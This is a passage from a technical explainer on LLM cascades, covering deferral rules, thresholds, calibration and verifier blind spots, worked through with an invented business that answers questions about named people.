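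Probes can also be combined with token probabilities. Chen, Chen and Yen (2026), in *Confidence-Driven Multi-Scale Model Selection for Cost-Efficient Inference*, trained a probe to predict whether the small model could answer a question, and also checked the probability the small model gave its chosen answer. A low score on either sent the question to a larger model. They tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The cascade scored 83.2%, compared with 83.6% for the large model alone, and reportedly used 36% less computing. That figure leaves out the small model's work on questions it passed on, and including it would lower the saving to about 30%.

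Their results on PopQA, a set of questions about particular entities, are more relevant to named people and much less encouraging. PopQA isn't multiple choice, so Chen and colleagues couldn't use the probabilities of the answer options. They instead prompted the model to begin its reply with "Answer" and measured the probability of that word, because they had noticed that uncertain models often strayed from the format. The cascade saved only 7% of the cost and answered 34.2% of the questions wrongly, compared with 32.1% for the large model alone. It answered 64.6% correctly, while escalating questions at random for the same cost would have answered roughly 60% to 63% correctly. But the small model was right only a third of the time, so few of its answers were worth keeping.

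### Confident errors about people

Every signal described so far depends on some sign that the model is uncertain. When a model produces a false statement as readily as a true one, the signal has little to detect.

Such errors are not rare. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers that models gave despite having the relevant knowledge. Between 9% and 43% of these came with high certainty, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that some confident errors recur in different settings, so repeated sampling would probably return the same false answer. If 30% of the hypothetical small model's errors about people were of this kind, 1,800 a day would get past a deferral rule based on confidence, almost as many as the strong model makes on all 20,000 named-person queries.

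Both papers deal with facts that the models had learned. With an obscure surgeon, the model has no stored fact for its answer to conflict with, but there may still be signs that the subject is rare. *TailNLG* (2026), which tests how well models turn database facts into sentences, found higher perplexity for rare subjects than for well-known ones. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability that a model gives each token, so higher values mean less predictable text. High perplexity is a useful warning that the subject is unfamiliar, but an unusual name can also raise the perplexity of a true sentence.

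The name-recognition features have a similar limitation. *Do I Know This Entity?* classed people and things as known or unknown by how accurately the model recalled several facts about each, so a surgeon could count as known even if the model has no information about her licence.

All these signals can miss errors caused by leading questions. If a user asks why Maria Keller lost her medical licence when she never lost it, the model can reply that patients complained about her. Most of the accusation repeats the question, so its tokens are easy to predict. Ten samples, or several small models, may all accept the premise. A probe for made-up details finds none. Combining the signals therefore gives less protection than their separate results suggest, because they can all fail on the same answer. Catching this error requires evidence from outside the model, such as a regulator's register.

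### Errors that the strong model can correct

A cascade gains accuracy only from errors that the strong model corrects, so a signal that is good at finding the small model's errors can still select queries that the strong model also gets wrong.

*EpiArb* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested this on decision models that answered questions such as whether a security policy allowed an action. It compared the margin with an internal signal that rises when the model components that process the evidence support a different option from the model's final choice. The margin was better at detecting errors, with an AUROC of 0.893 against 0.841, but the internal signal was better at finding errors that the larger model would correct, at 0.957 against 0.903. The first pair of figures comes from a validation set and the second from a test set, so differences between the questions could explain part of the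 reversal. But the internal signal also led to higher accuracy when each signal was used to choose which 20% of 481 questions to escalate, at 98.3% against 95.8% for the margin.

Their tests also include a set of phishing emails on which the small model was right 76.2% of the time and the larger, supposedly stronger model 52.5%. Escalating 20% of the emails by margin lowered accuracy to 74.8%. Li and Chen also found that for one family of decision models, escalating by confidence didn't always beat escalating at random.

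The same mismatch could easily arise with questions about people. A signal that tracks rarity would escalate questions about obscure people first, but in the invented test, escalating questions about moderately well-known people prevents more errors per question.

### Testing a signal on people

Few published studies test these signals on facts about people. The most direct test uses 21 biographies written by GPT-4. Obeso and colleagues included biographical questions, but these were about famous people and mixed with other topics, and PopQA covers many kinds of subject. None of these tests measures how well a signal catches false accusations against little-known people, so a business has to measure that itself.

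An overall AUROC can be misleading. In the invented test, the small model got 10% of the questions about well-known people wrong, 37.5% of those about people of middling prominence and 40% of those about obscure people. A score that reflected only how famous a person is would have an AUROC of 0.65 on this test, close to the 0.678 that Burleigh measured for Flash-Lite. But within each group its AUROC would be 0.5, so it couldn't distinguish a true statement about Maria Keller from a false one.

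The business should therefore calculate AUROC separately for each level of prominence and for questions that contain an accusation. Each group needs enough errors to give a precise figure, and the invented test has too few for well-known people, with only 30 wrong answers. The business should also read the wrong answers with the highest scores, since the system would deliver those. If many of them are false accusations, a different threshold won't solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to save money would let them through.

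## Setting the deferral rule, the thresholds and the number of models

A confidence score helps only if the system has a rule for acting on it. The oldest such rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In papers from 1957 and 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine should refuse to name a character instead of risking a mistake.

Chow's rule puts a price on each outcome. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and a rejection costs d, a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has a chance q of being right, giving it costs 1 − q on average, so the machine should reject it when

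q < 1 − d

Suppose the invented business can pay a person 20 cents to look up a surgeon's record, and a wrong answer does $1 of harm. Then d is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.80. The system holds back an answer about Maria Keller that scores 0.62 and delivers one that scores 0.91.

The rule gives the best result only if the score is the true chance that the answer is right and the expected loss from a rejection is the same for every query. The second condition nearly holds when rejected queries go to a person who checks a medical register, but not when they go to a strong model, because the model makes more mistakes on some queries than on others.

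### The best rule for two models

In 2023 Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out the best possible rule for a cascade of two models. They add up three things: the share of all queries on which the system delivers a wrong answer from the small model, the share on which it delivers a wrong answer from the strong model, and c times the escalation rate. Here c is the price of an escalation, measured in errors. The sum is lowest when the system defers every query x for which

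q₂(x) − q₁(x) > c

where q₁(x) and q₂(x) are the small and strong models' chances of answering that query correctly. In other words, the system should defer when the strong model's advantage is worth more than its price. This is the earlier harm rule, applied to one query at a time. For the invented business, c is the strong model's $0.02 divided by the harm of an error. If an error does $1 of harm, the system should escalate whenever the strong model is more than 2 percentage points likelier to be right. If an error does 10 cents of harm, the advantage has to exceed 20 points.

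A business with a fixed budget may prefer to cap the share of questions it escalates. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, each cap corresponds to some value of c, so the rule keeps the same form.

The loss from a bad decision is the gap between the strong model's advantage and c. When c is 0.02, keeping a query on the small model loses 0.01 of an error if the strong model has a 3-point advantage, and 0.58 of an error if it has a 60-point advantage. A rule can therefore be imprecise about borderline queries, but it has to defer those where the small model is probably wrong and the strong model is probably right.

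A cascade cannot apply the formula directly, because estimating q₂(x) from the strong model's output would mean running and paying for that model before deciding whether to defer. In practice, the system has to predict the difference from the query and the small model's output.

### When the small model's confidence is enough

Most cascades ignore q₂ and defer whenever the small model's confidence is low. Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that this works as well as the best rule if q₁ and q₁ − q₂ rank queries in the same order. The simplest case is when the strong model is equally likely to be right on every query, because subtracting a constant doesn't change the order. The best rule is then Chow's, with d equal to the strong model's error rate plus c.

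The invented test of 1,000 named-person queries does not meet this condition, because the small model does worst on obscure people but the strong model helps most with moderately well-known people. With 400 escalations, the business prevents 90 errors if it starts with the obscure group and 120 if it uses them all on the moderately well-known group.

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify three situations in which confidence alone can do badly. One is when the stronger model is a specialist. If the business's second model knows medicine well and politics poorly, doubtful answers about politicians will go to a model that may know less than the first. Another is when the correct answers are noisy. If two surgeons share the name Dr Keller, both models have to guess which one the user means, so escalating the question costs more and still produces a guess.

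The third situation is a change between a model's training data and the questions it now receives. If a regulator restored Keller's licence after the small model's training ended, the model could give an outdated answer with high confidence. A strong model with more recent training might answer correctly, but the system would never send it the question.

### Training the rule on data

Learning to defer means training the deferral rule on data that shows which queries each model or person answers correctly. In its classic form, researchers train the first model and the rule together, and the "expert" that takes the deferred queries can be a person or another model. The sum that Jitkrittum and colleagues minimise is a special case of Mozannar and Sontag's 2020 objective. A business that rents its language models usually can't retrain them, so it keeps both models fixed and trains only the rule.

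The objective is hard to train on because it counts errors. A tiny change to one of the rule's internal numbers usually changes no decision and leaves the count the same, but occasionally it flips a decision and the count jumps. Standard training methods follow the slope of the objective, which here is zero almost everywhere. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that they choose because minimising it should also lead to a good rule. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give, and rewards that answer when the expert is right.

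With two fixed models, a simpler surrogate works. For each checked query, the business records a number z, which is 1 if only the strong model was right, −1 if only the small model was right, and 0 otherwise. It then trains a function g(x) to predict z by minimising squared error. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of z over queries like x, which equals q₂(x) − q₁(x), the quantity in the best rule. The system defers when g(x) exceeds c.

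Jitkrittum and colleagues describe two kinds of trained deferral rule. One predicts the difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. The other predicts the strong model's confidence from the small model's output and subtracts the small model's actual confidence. They found that trained rules could do much better than confidence alone in the three problem situations. The gain may vanish if the strong model's probabilities are already accurate and the small model's are nearly as good, because training then has nothing to add.

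Trained rules also need many checked answers. If the strong model corrects 220 errors in 1,000 queries and adds 20 new ones, z is zero for the other 760. The models differ in correctness on only 240 queries, and few of those may contain an accusation, so the rule could easily miss the cases that matter most.

The results on language models are mixed. Bouchard tested two rules trained on z and seven scores that only estimate whether the current model is right. The rule that used a numerical summary of the question and answer did best of the nine on general knowledge, mathematics and programming, but worst on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. On SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions, both trained rules did worse than an untrained score computed from token probabilities. A business that answers questions about people should probably start with an untrained score and check whether training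 improves on it.

### Placing the threshold

Bouchard derived a condition that the best threshold, τ, normally meets in a two-model cascade:

m₂(τ) − m₁(τ) = λ × γ(τ)

Among queries that score exactly τ, the small model answers a share m₁(τ) correctly and the strong model a share m₂(τ), and the strong model costs γ(τ) on average. λ is the accuracy gained per extra dollar at this threshold. A business that would pay up to $1 to prevent an error should set λ at one error per dollar. If the strong model costs $0.02 per query, the business should stop escalating when that model's advantage has shrunk to 2 points. The condition applies to queries at the threshold because escalation can be worth its cost on average even when it isn't for the last thousand queries escalated.

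Suppose the invented business's small model is confident on 12,000 of the day's 20,000 named-person queries and wrong on 20% of those 12,000. The system escalates the other 8,000, and the strong model gets 15% of them wrong. Users then receive 2,400 wrong answers from the small model and 1,200 from the strong one.

| Named-person queries per day (invented example) | Cost | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
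| Small model only | $20 | 6,000 |
| Cascade that escalates 8,000 at random | $180 | 4,400 |
| Cascade that escalates the 8,000 least confident | $180 | 3,600 |
| Cascade that escalates all 20,000 | $420 | 2,000 |
| Router that sends all 20,000 to the strong model | $400 | 2,000 |

Escalating by score prevents 800 more errors than random escalation at the same cost. Stopping at 8,000 escalations saves $240 a day compared with escalating everything but leaves 1,600 more errors, which would have cost 15 cents each to avoid. The first 8,000 escalations cost less than 7 cents per error prevented. If a wrong answer about a person does more than 15 cents of harm on average, the threshold is too low.

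The 15 cents per prevented error is an average, so escalating every query may still not be worthwhile. Suppose that on the 5,000 most confident answers the small model is wrong 4% of the time and the strong model 3%. Escalating those queries costs $100 and prevents 50 errors, or $2 per prevented error. Escalating the other 7,000 costs $140 and prevents 1,550 errors, or about 9 cents per prevented error. If each error does $1 of harm, the best cascade escalates 15,000 queries and keeps the small model's answers to the other 5,000. It costs $320 and leaves 2,050 errors. The router costs $80 more and leaves 50 fewer errors, so it becomes the better choice once an error does more than $1.60 of harm.

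These calculations treat every error as equally harmful. If the 200 errors left among the most confident answers include many false accusations, the business should escalate those answers too.

To find the threshold, a business can run both models on a sample of queries whose answers have been checked, sort the queries by score and try every threshold. Bouchard also built a search that uses the condition to find good thresholds. In all 20 comparisons, its average accuracy on new queries was within 0.12 points of an exhaustive search, but with only two models it was 7–11% slower, so trying every threshold is easier. Either way, the business needs a second sample to measure the result, because the best threshold on one sample is partly the best by chance.

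Small samples make the last step uncertain. Suppose the business checks 100 queries near the threshold and finds ten that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Chance alone then moves the measured advantage by about 3 points, which is more than the 2 points the business is looking for. The business needs to check several thousand queries near the threshold or accept a rough estimate.

### Thresholds calculated from calibrated scores

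If the scores are calibrated, the business can calculate a threshold instead of searching for one. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Uncertainty Cascades for Efficient Heterogeneous Model Collaboration*, accept the small model's answer when its calibrated confidence is at least

strong model's accuracy − price of calling it

with the price again measured in errors. They prove that the loss from miscalibration is no larger than the average calibration error, provided that the strong model's accuracy doesn't vary with the small model's confidence. When the business replaces the small model, it only has to recalibrate the new one.

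In the invented example, with harm at $1, this gives a threshold of 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88. But the strong model is right on only 85% of the queries that the system escalates, because they are harder. Using that figure lowers the threshold to 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83. A business that uses the strong model's overall accuracy will pay for escalations that improve accuracy little or not at all.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the method with an 8-billion-parameter and a 26-billion-parameter model on six multiple-choice benchmarks. It skipped about 47% of the calls to the larger model, but the total cost fell by only 16% because every query still went through the smaller model, which cost nearly a third as much as the larger one. Average accuracy was 70.4%, against 69.1% for the larger model alone. The method could beat the larger model because it sometimes combined both models' scores for each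 option, which isn't possible in the same way when the models write biographies.

*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) used calibrated thresholds on 75,000 photo searches from a business product, where the models had to pick out details such as the camera, lens and aperture. The method averages the gap between the two most probable tokens at each position, then converts the result to an error probability by isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. The average calibration error fell from 0.12 to 0.03. Kotte then chose the cheapest threshold that reached a target of 0.91 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong details, and reports a saving of 31% compared with using the larger model for everything. The larger model alone scored 0.932.

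Kotte's 31% saving is too high for a cascade. The cost formula counts only the larger model's cost for an escalated query, although the small model has to run first to produce the uncertainty score. The published cost implies that about 53% of queries were escalated. Adding the small model's cost for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

Kotte's experiment doesn't establish the paper's other conclusion, that calibration deserves more engineering effort than threshold tuning. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two scores, though it can create ties, so a threshold tuned on the raw scores with the same data would escalate almost the same queries. The benefit of calibration is convenience, because a business with calibrated scores can recalculate its threshold when a price changes or it revises its estimate of harm.

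Kotte assumes, as Zhang and colleagues do, that the strong model is as accurate on escalated queries as it is overall. In Kotte's test on searches, the strong model scored 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 overall, so the assumption held well. It is less likely to hold for questions about people, because a fact that the small model lacks is more likely to be missing from the strong model too.

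### How many models a cascade needs

A cascade can have more than two models. FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023, was an early and influential example. It chose a sequence of commercial models and a threshold for each, based on a learned score. Chen, Zaharia and Zou used sequences of three models in their experiments and, according to Bouchard, didn't compare these sequences with the best possible pair.

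Bouchard made that comparison using eight models, from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, five benchmarks and nine deferral scores. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used a program to search for the best single model and the best cascades of up to two, three, four and five models. Bouchard selected them on half of the questions, measured their accuracy on the other half, and repeated this with 50 different splits. The table shows the range across the nine scores, in percentage points of average accuracy.

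| Benchmark | Two models compared with the best single model | Up to three models compared with up to two |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +2.3 to +3.9 | −0.95 to +0.27 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | +5.3 to +7.2 | −0.50 to +0.43 |
| MATH (mathematics) | +2.1 to +3.5 | −1.52 to −0.07 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | +6.2 to +8.2 | −2.24 to −0.02 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | +4.7 to +7.3 | −0.21 to −0.01 |

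There are 135 comparisons between a limit of two models and a limit of three, four or five. In 118 of them, the higher limit didn't improve average accuracy, and the largest gain was 0.43 points. The largest loss was 4.49 points, on SimpleQA with up to five models and one of the trained rules.

Adding models can make a cascade worse because a longer cascade has more thresholds to fit to the same data. The search often chose three models because they looked better on the first half of the questions, but the advantage disappeared on the second half. Overfitting is only part of the explanation. Even when Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same questions, where overfitting could only inflate their results, a third model added at most 0.9 points at any budget. The spacing of prices between the cheapest and most expensive models also made little difference with real scores.

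Results from image recognition are more favourable to long cascades. Zhang and colleagues started with one very small and one large image model, then added models of intermediate size. The four-model cascade had the lowest cost, at 37% of the large model's, compared with 61% for the original pair. Its accuracy was 86.05%, against 86.22% for the pair and 86.74% for the large model. However, they didn't look for the best pair, and one with a better first model might have achieved much of the same saving.

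For questions about people, a business should start with two models and add a third only if it helps on queries that weren't used to choose the thresholds. A third model adds delay for users whose queries pass through all three.

### Difficulty that both models share

Bouchard also derived a formula for how much a score improves on random escalation. For two models and answers that are either right or wrong, the average gain in accuracy over all escalation rates from 0 to 100% is

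π₁(1 − π₁)(A₁ − ½) − π₂(1 − π₂)(A₂ − ½)

π₁ and π₂ are the shares of queries that the small and strong models get right. A₁ is the score's AUROC for the small model's answers, and A₂ is the AUROC of the same score for the strong model's answers. A high A₁ helps, because low scores then pick out the small model's errors. A high A₂ hurts, because low scores then also pick out queries that the strong model gets wrong.

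This happens in the invented test. A score that reflects only how famous a person is has an AUROC of 0.65 for the small model and 0.69 for the strong one. If every answer that isn't wrong counts as right, π₁ is 0.70 and π₂ is 0.90, so the gain is 0.21 × 0.15 − 0.09 × 0.19, or about 1.4 percentage points. If the score had been unrelated to the strong model's errors, the gain would have been 3.2 points. At low escalation rates, the fame score does no better than random selection. Escalating the 300 queries about obscure people prevents 60 errors, the same number that escalating 300 random queries would prevent on average.

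In Bouchard's simulations, the benefit of adding a third model to a cascade depended on how much the scores reflected each question's difficulty for the other models. The simulated scores had an AUROC of 0.9, compared with 0.63 to 0.80 for the real scores in the best two-model cascades. When the simulated scores reflected only whether the current model was right, a third model improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.44 to 1.07 points. When they also included the highest share of shared difficulty, with the AUROC still at 0.9, a third model reduced accuracy on those four benchmarks by 0.04 to 0.15 points.

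On SimpleQA, the simulated score's advantage over random escalation fell from 3.2 points to −1.8, so escalating by the score did worse than escalating at random even though it detected the current model's errors extremely well. This can happen because the factor π(1 − π) in the formula is largest for a model that is right half the time and small for one that is nearly always wrong. Llama 3.1-8B got 4.4% of SimpleQA right and GPT-4o got 38.2%, which gives factors of 0.042 and 0.236. With that pair, a score with an AUROC of 0.90 for Llama would do worse than random if its AUROC for GPT-4o were above 0.57. Cascades that start with a very weak model on obscure facts are most at risk of this problem.

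Real scores also did poorly on SimpleQA at identifying the questions that the first model got wrong and the second got right. Bouchard measured AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53, about the same as guessing. Yet SimpleQA is the benchmark on which two-model cascades gained most over the best affordable single model, whichever score they used.

Much of that gain probably doesn't come from the scores. With $5,000 a day, the invented business can't afford the strong model for all its traffic, so its best single model is the small one, with an error rate of 10.4%. Escalating 20% of queries at random lowers the rate to 9.1%, because the cascade spends money that would otherwise go unused. When a seller claims that its cascade beats any single model at the same price, the buyer should ask how much better it is than random escalation.

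### Different thresholds for different queries

A single threshold treats all queries alike, although the same score can mean different things for different queries. Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026) studied this at Amazon in *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*. A small model filled in product details, such as a weight or a colour, or stated that no value applied. The system scored each answer by its average token log-probability and sent doubtful ones to a model with 235 billion parameters.

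Mansoori and colleagues gave each type of detail its own threshold for two reasons. A single threshold would have escalated 14% of yes-or-no details but 48% of free text, and the score was better at finding errors in numbers (AUROC of about 0.86) than in free text (0.72). They also kept all the small model's "no value" answers, which were right 88% of the time.

| System | Share escalated | Values given that were right | Right values found | Cost (small model = 1) |
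|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0% | 79.1% | 90.2% | 1.0 |
| Large model only | 100% | 75.5% | 67.7% | 19.8 |
| One threshold for all values | 26.4% | 81.7% | 84.7% | 6.0 |
| A threshold for each type | 19.3% | 81.5% | 86.2% | 4.6 |

Separate thresholds cut escalations by more than a quarter compared with a single threshold, and kept nearly the same share of values right. But the cascade still cost 4.6 times as much as the small model alone. The share of the cascade's values that were right was 2.4 points higher, but the share of right values it found was 4 points lower. The large model was worse than the small one on both measures. Mansoori and colleagues had trained the small model on about 9 million examples of this task, which raised the share of its values that were right from 68.8% to 79.1%. Even before that training, it found more of the right values than the large model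 did. Under the rule for two models, escalation makes sense here only for queries on which the large model does better.

They set the thresholds so that the system would escalate about 20% of each type. This is simple and limits overfitting, but under Bouchard's condition the business should escalate more of the types for which an extra dollar prevents more errors, and none of a type on which the second model is no better.

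For the invented business, harm is the main reason to use separate thresholds. The table is based on the assumptions that scores are calibrated within each type and that the strong model is right on 96% of ordinary queries and 85% of the escalated queries about people.

| Type of query (invented example) | Harm of an error | Price of escalation, in errors | Accept the small model's answer from |
|---|---|---|---|
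| Ordinary | $0.10 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| About a person, no accusation | $1 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| About a person, with an accusation | $100 | 0.0002 | 0.85 |

A hundredfold increase in harm raises the threshold only from 0.83 to 0.85, because a small model's answer that is 90% likely to be right is still better than a strong model's answer that is 85% likely to be right. For accusations, the business has to compare the small model's answer with something more reliable than the strong model. If a person can check the register for 20 cents without making mistakes, the threshold for asking that person is 0.998 under Chow's rule.

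The business also needs a separate rule for when the small model answers "I don't know." If it counts only wrong answers, it should never escalate these questions, because the strong model can only add errors. If it also values right answers, it has to decide how many more of them would justify one more wrong answer.

### What the saving has to pay for

Someone has to build the deferral rule, check the answers it learns from and update it when a model changes. In *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, Nambiar (2026) describes an experiment on a banking benchmark, with instructions adapted to each model because the same prompt can lead different models to fail in different ways. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model. Nambiar measured both the full inference cost and success on tasks set aside for testing, at three budget levels.

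The 7% in the title represents a much larger saving than most cascades achieve, but better instructions may account for much of it, since only one configuration used a larger model for hard cases. The costs also leave out developers' time. For the invented business, the cascade that escalates 8,000 named-person queries saves $220 a day compared with the router, or about $80,000 a year, which may not cover the cost of building and maintaining it.

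Nambiar's method also depends on telling successful runs from failed ones. In banking, a program can often check whether the right payment went to the right account. But a person usually has to check whether a surgeon once lost her licence, so each example needed to set a threshold costs far more than an answer.

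## Using a second model to check the first

A deferral rule based on the small model's confidence misses errors that the model makes confidently. Some cascades therefore use a checker, a second model that reads the question and the small model's answer, then accepts or rejects it. The system returns the answers the checker accepts and escalates the rest.

A confidence score describes how the small model arrived at its answer, while a checker judges the answer itself. If the small model confidently and falsely writes that Maria Keller lost her medical licence, a checker trained on more information about her could still reject the claim. If the checker's training data didn't mention her, it could only judge whether the claim sounds plausible, which it does.

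The key figure is the checker's blind-spot rate, the share of the small model's wrong answers that it accepts. At a rate of 0.4, a checker would accept 2,400 of the 6,000 wrong answers about people that the small model in the invented example gives each day.

Some early designs had the small model check its own answers. In AutoMix, which Aman Madaan and colleagues presented in 2024, the small model judged its answer before the system decided whether to call a larger one. This is cheap, but models tend to accept their own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites tests by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, although they caught the same errors when they came from an outside source. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,000 wrong answers would reach users.

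### Blind spots on mathematics problems

To measure a blind-spot rate, researchers need to know which answers are wrong without relying on the checker. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) used mathematics problems with known solutions. The checker received the problem and the small model's working, but not the solution. A program compared the small model's final answer with the solution. The small models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

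In the first test, the checker was always OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and only the small model changed. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the blind-spot rate rose from 0.12 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the one with 14 billion parameters. The differences among the three largest models were within the margin of error, so the rate seems to level off. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to weak models making obvious mistakes, while stronger ones make subtle mistakes that read like correct solutions.

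A stronger model can have a higher blind-spot rate and still give users fewer wrong answers, because it makes fewer errors overall. The share of queries that end in an accepted error is the small model's error rate times the blind-spot rate. A model that is wrong 60% of the time, with a blind-spot rate of 0.12, produces about seven accepted errors per 100 queries. One that is wrong 10% of the time, with a rate of 0.55, produces five or six.

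The rates for the larger models may also be too high. In the study, the 32-billion-parameter model was marked wrong on 67 of 300 school problems, or 22%, whereas Alibaba reported an error rate of about 4% for it on the same benchmark. If the grading program marked some correct answers as wrong, perhaps because of their format, the checker was right to accept them, but the study would have counted them as blind spots.

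*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, supports the overall pattern. It tested 15 models as both problem-solvers and checkers, and added a second grading step to catch correct answers that a program had marked wrong. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern also held on exam questions that test knowledge. Weaker models' solutions more often contained visible faults, such as self-contradictions. A checker would find few faults of that kind in a one-sentence claim about a surgeon.

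### The cost of a stricter checker

In their second test, Rajput and colleagues paired the same 7-billion-parameter model with different checkers on harder problems from the MATH benchmark. The blind-spot rate was 0.42 with GPT-4o mini, 0.05 with GPT-4.1 and 0.09 with GPT-5 mini. But GPT-4.1 rejected so many answers that the system would escalate 46% of queries, although the small model was wrong on only 39%. Rajput and colleagues conclude that a business can remove the blind spot only by giving up the saving.

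That conclusion is too strong. Even a perfect checker would escalate 39% of these queries, because the small model gets that many wrong. Based on the figures, GPT-4.1 appears to have rejected about 15% of the small model's correct answers, which added about nine percentage points to the escalation rate. Most of the escalations were necessary, and the small model was a poor choice for such hard problems.

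The larger expense is that the checker has to read every answer, including the ones it accepts. If a check costs v, the cost formula for a cascade becomes

average cost per query = c₁ + v + r × c₂

Reading 1,000 tokens of question and answer costs $0.008 at Claude Fable 5.2's rates, two fifths of what the invented business pays for a full answer from its strong model. It costs $0.0001 at Claude Haiku 5.5's rates. The table applies these prices to the 20,000 named-person queries and counts every answer that isn't wrong as right. The strong checker has GPT-4.1's error rates in mathematics, which are probably optimistic for questions about people.

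| System (invented example, per day) | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Queries that the strong model answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap checker, blind-spot rate 0.40, rejects 10% of right answers | 2,400 | 1,400 | 5,000 | $122 |
| Strong checker, blind-spot rate 0.05, rejects 15% of right answers | 300 | 2,100 | 7,800 | $336 |
| Router that sends everything to the strong model | none | none | 20,000 | $400 |

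The cheap checker compares well with the confidence rule in the earlier example, which escalated 8,000 queries for $180 and also let 2,400 errors through. The strong checker saves only $64 a day over using the strong model for everything. If it wrote just 100 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, the cascade would cost $416, more than the router. A strong checker therefore makes sense mainly where answers take many more tokens to write than to check, or where the check catches errors the strong model would make if it answered the question.

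### Why the system's own figures look good

A business that runs a checker already has a way to estimate its error rate, because it can put delivered answers through the checker and count how many fail. In one of Rajput and colleagues' experiments, which used the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini and the school problems, this estimate stayed at about 3% while the true share of wrong answers among those delivered ranged from 14% to 32%. The researchers repeatedly retrained the small model during this experiment, which made it worse. With a copy they left unchanged, the true error rate stayed near 13%.

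The cheap checker in the invented example shows how such a gap arises. It accepts 15,000 answers, 2,400 of them wrong, and the strong model answers the other 5,000 queries. If the strong model gets 1,000 of those wrong, users receive 3,400 wrong answers out of 20,000, an error rate of 17%.

Now the business runs the delivered answers through the same checker. The checker has already accepted the 15,000 answers from the small model, so it accepts them again and counts the 2,400 errors among them as correct. It can reject only the strong model's answers. If it rejects right and wrong answers at the same rates as it did for the small model, it rejects 600 of the 1,000 wrong ones and 400 of the 4,000 right ones. The business then reports 1,000 errors, or 5% of the 20,000 answers.

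The estimate also can't detect an increase in the errors that matter most, which are false answers convincing enough for the checker to accept. Suppose an update to the small model turns 900 accepted right answers into false ones, and the checker accepts those too. The true error rate rises to 21.5%, but the checker's verdicts haven't changed, so a manager would still see a reported error rate of 5% and an escalation rate of 25%.

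To find out how many errors the checker misses, the business needs a sample of accepted answers that someone has checked by other means, such as against a medical register. Running the same checker on more answers doesn't help, because it will miss the same kinds of errors. A different prompt or a newer version of the same model may change which errors are missed without showing how many there are.

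Rajput and colleagues ran each training experiment only once, so another run could produce a different path between 14% and 32%. The blind-spot measurements involved no training, so they don't have this problem. All the experiments used mathematics, and most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025. The estimate fails because the same checker is used twice, regardless of the number of runs, the subject or the models. But the size of the gap could be very different for questions about people.

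### Retraining on rejected answers

Each rejected answer seems to provide free training data, because the strong model then answers the query and the business can train the small model on that answer. If the small model improves, the system escalates fewer queries and costs less each month.

Rajput and colleagues tried training models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on corrected answers from GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o or a larger Qwen model. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small set of added parameters. The small model got worse with every teacher. As training continued on the accumulated corrections, its error rate eventually reached 100%, because the hard examples and unfamiliar style broke the format of its answers.

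The failure may be due to this recipe more than to retraining in general. The training data contained only problems the small model had apparently failed, with nothing to preserve what it already did well. Mixing in ordinary examples is a common remedy, and a larger model might also cope better. Rajput and colleagues describe their method as naive.

Even successful retraining would leave a problem. The training data contains only errors that the checker caught. In the invented example, the 2,400 accepted errors never enter it, so the small model could learn to avoid the other 3,600 and still make these. Rajput and colleagues express this as a rough floor on delivered errors:

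lowest delivered error rate ≈ original error rate × original blind-spot rate

For the invented business, the estimated floor is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12%, before adding the strong model's own errors. The true floor may be lower, because learning from one error can help the model avoid similar ones. In a simulation with a simple classifier instead of a language model, retraining reduced delivered errors from 33% to 25%, while the estimate based on the checker stayed at about 5%. When the classifier also trained on answers the checker had accepted, treating them as correct, delivered errors fell only to 30%. A business that retrains a model should at least leave those answers out unless someone has verified them.

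A safer option is to store the strong model's answers and show them to the small model when a similar question arrives. This doesn't change the small model's parameters, and the business can delete a bad example. In *From Deferral to Learning*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the strong model write general advice along with each answer, and gave the small model the two most similar stored entries. They compared this with an ordinary cascade, using GPT-3.5 Turbo as the small model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the strong one.

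| Test | System | Small model's accuracy | Cascade's accuracy | Queries sent to the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics) | Ordinary cascade | 15.0% | 66.0% | 59.4% |
| GSM-Symbolic (school mathematics) | With stored answers | 48.1% | 70.4% | 30.8% |
| NASA-History (facts about spaceflight) | Ordinary cascade | 66.2% | 71.9% | 26.7% |
| NASA-History (facts about spaceflight) | With stored answers | 66.7% | 72.6% | 22.5% |

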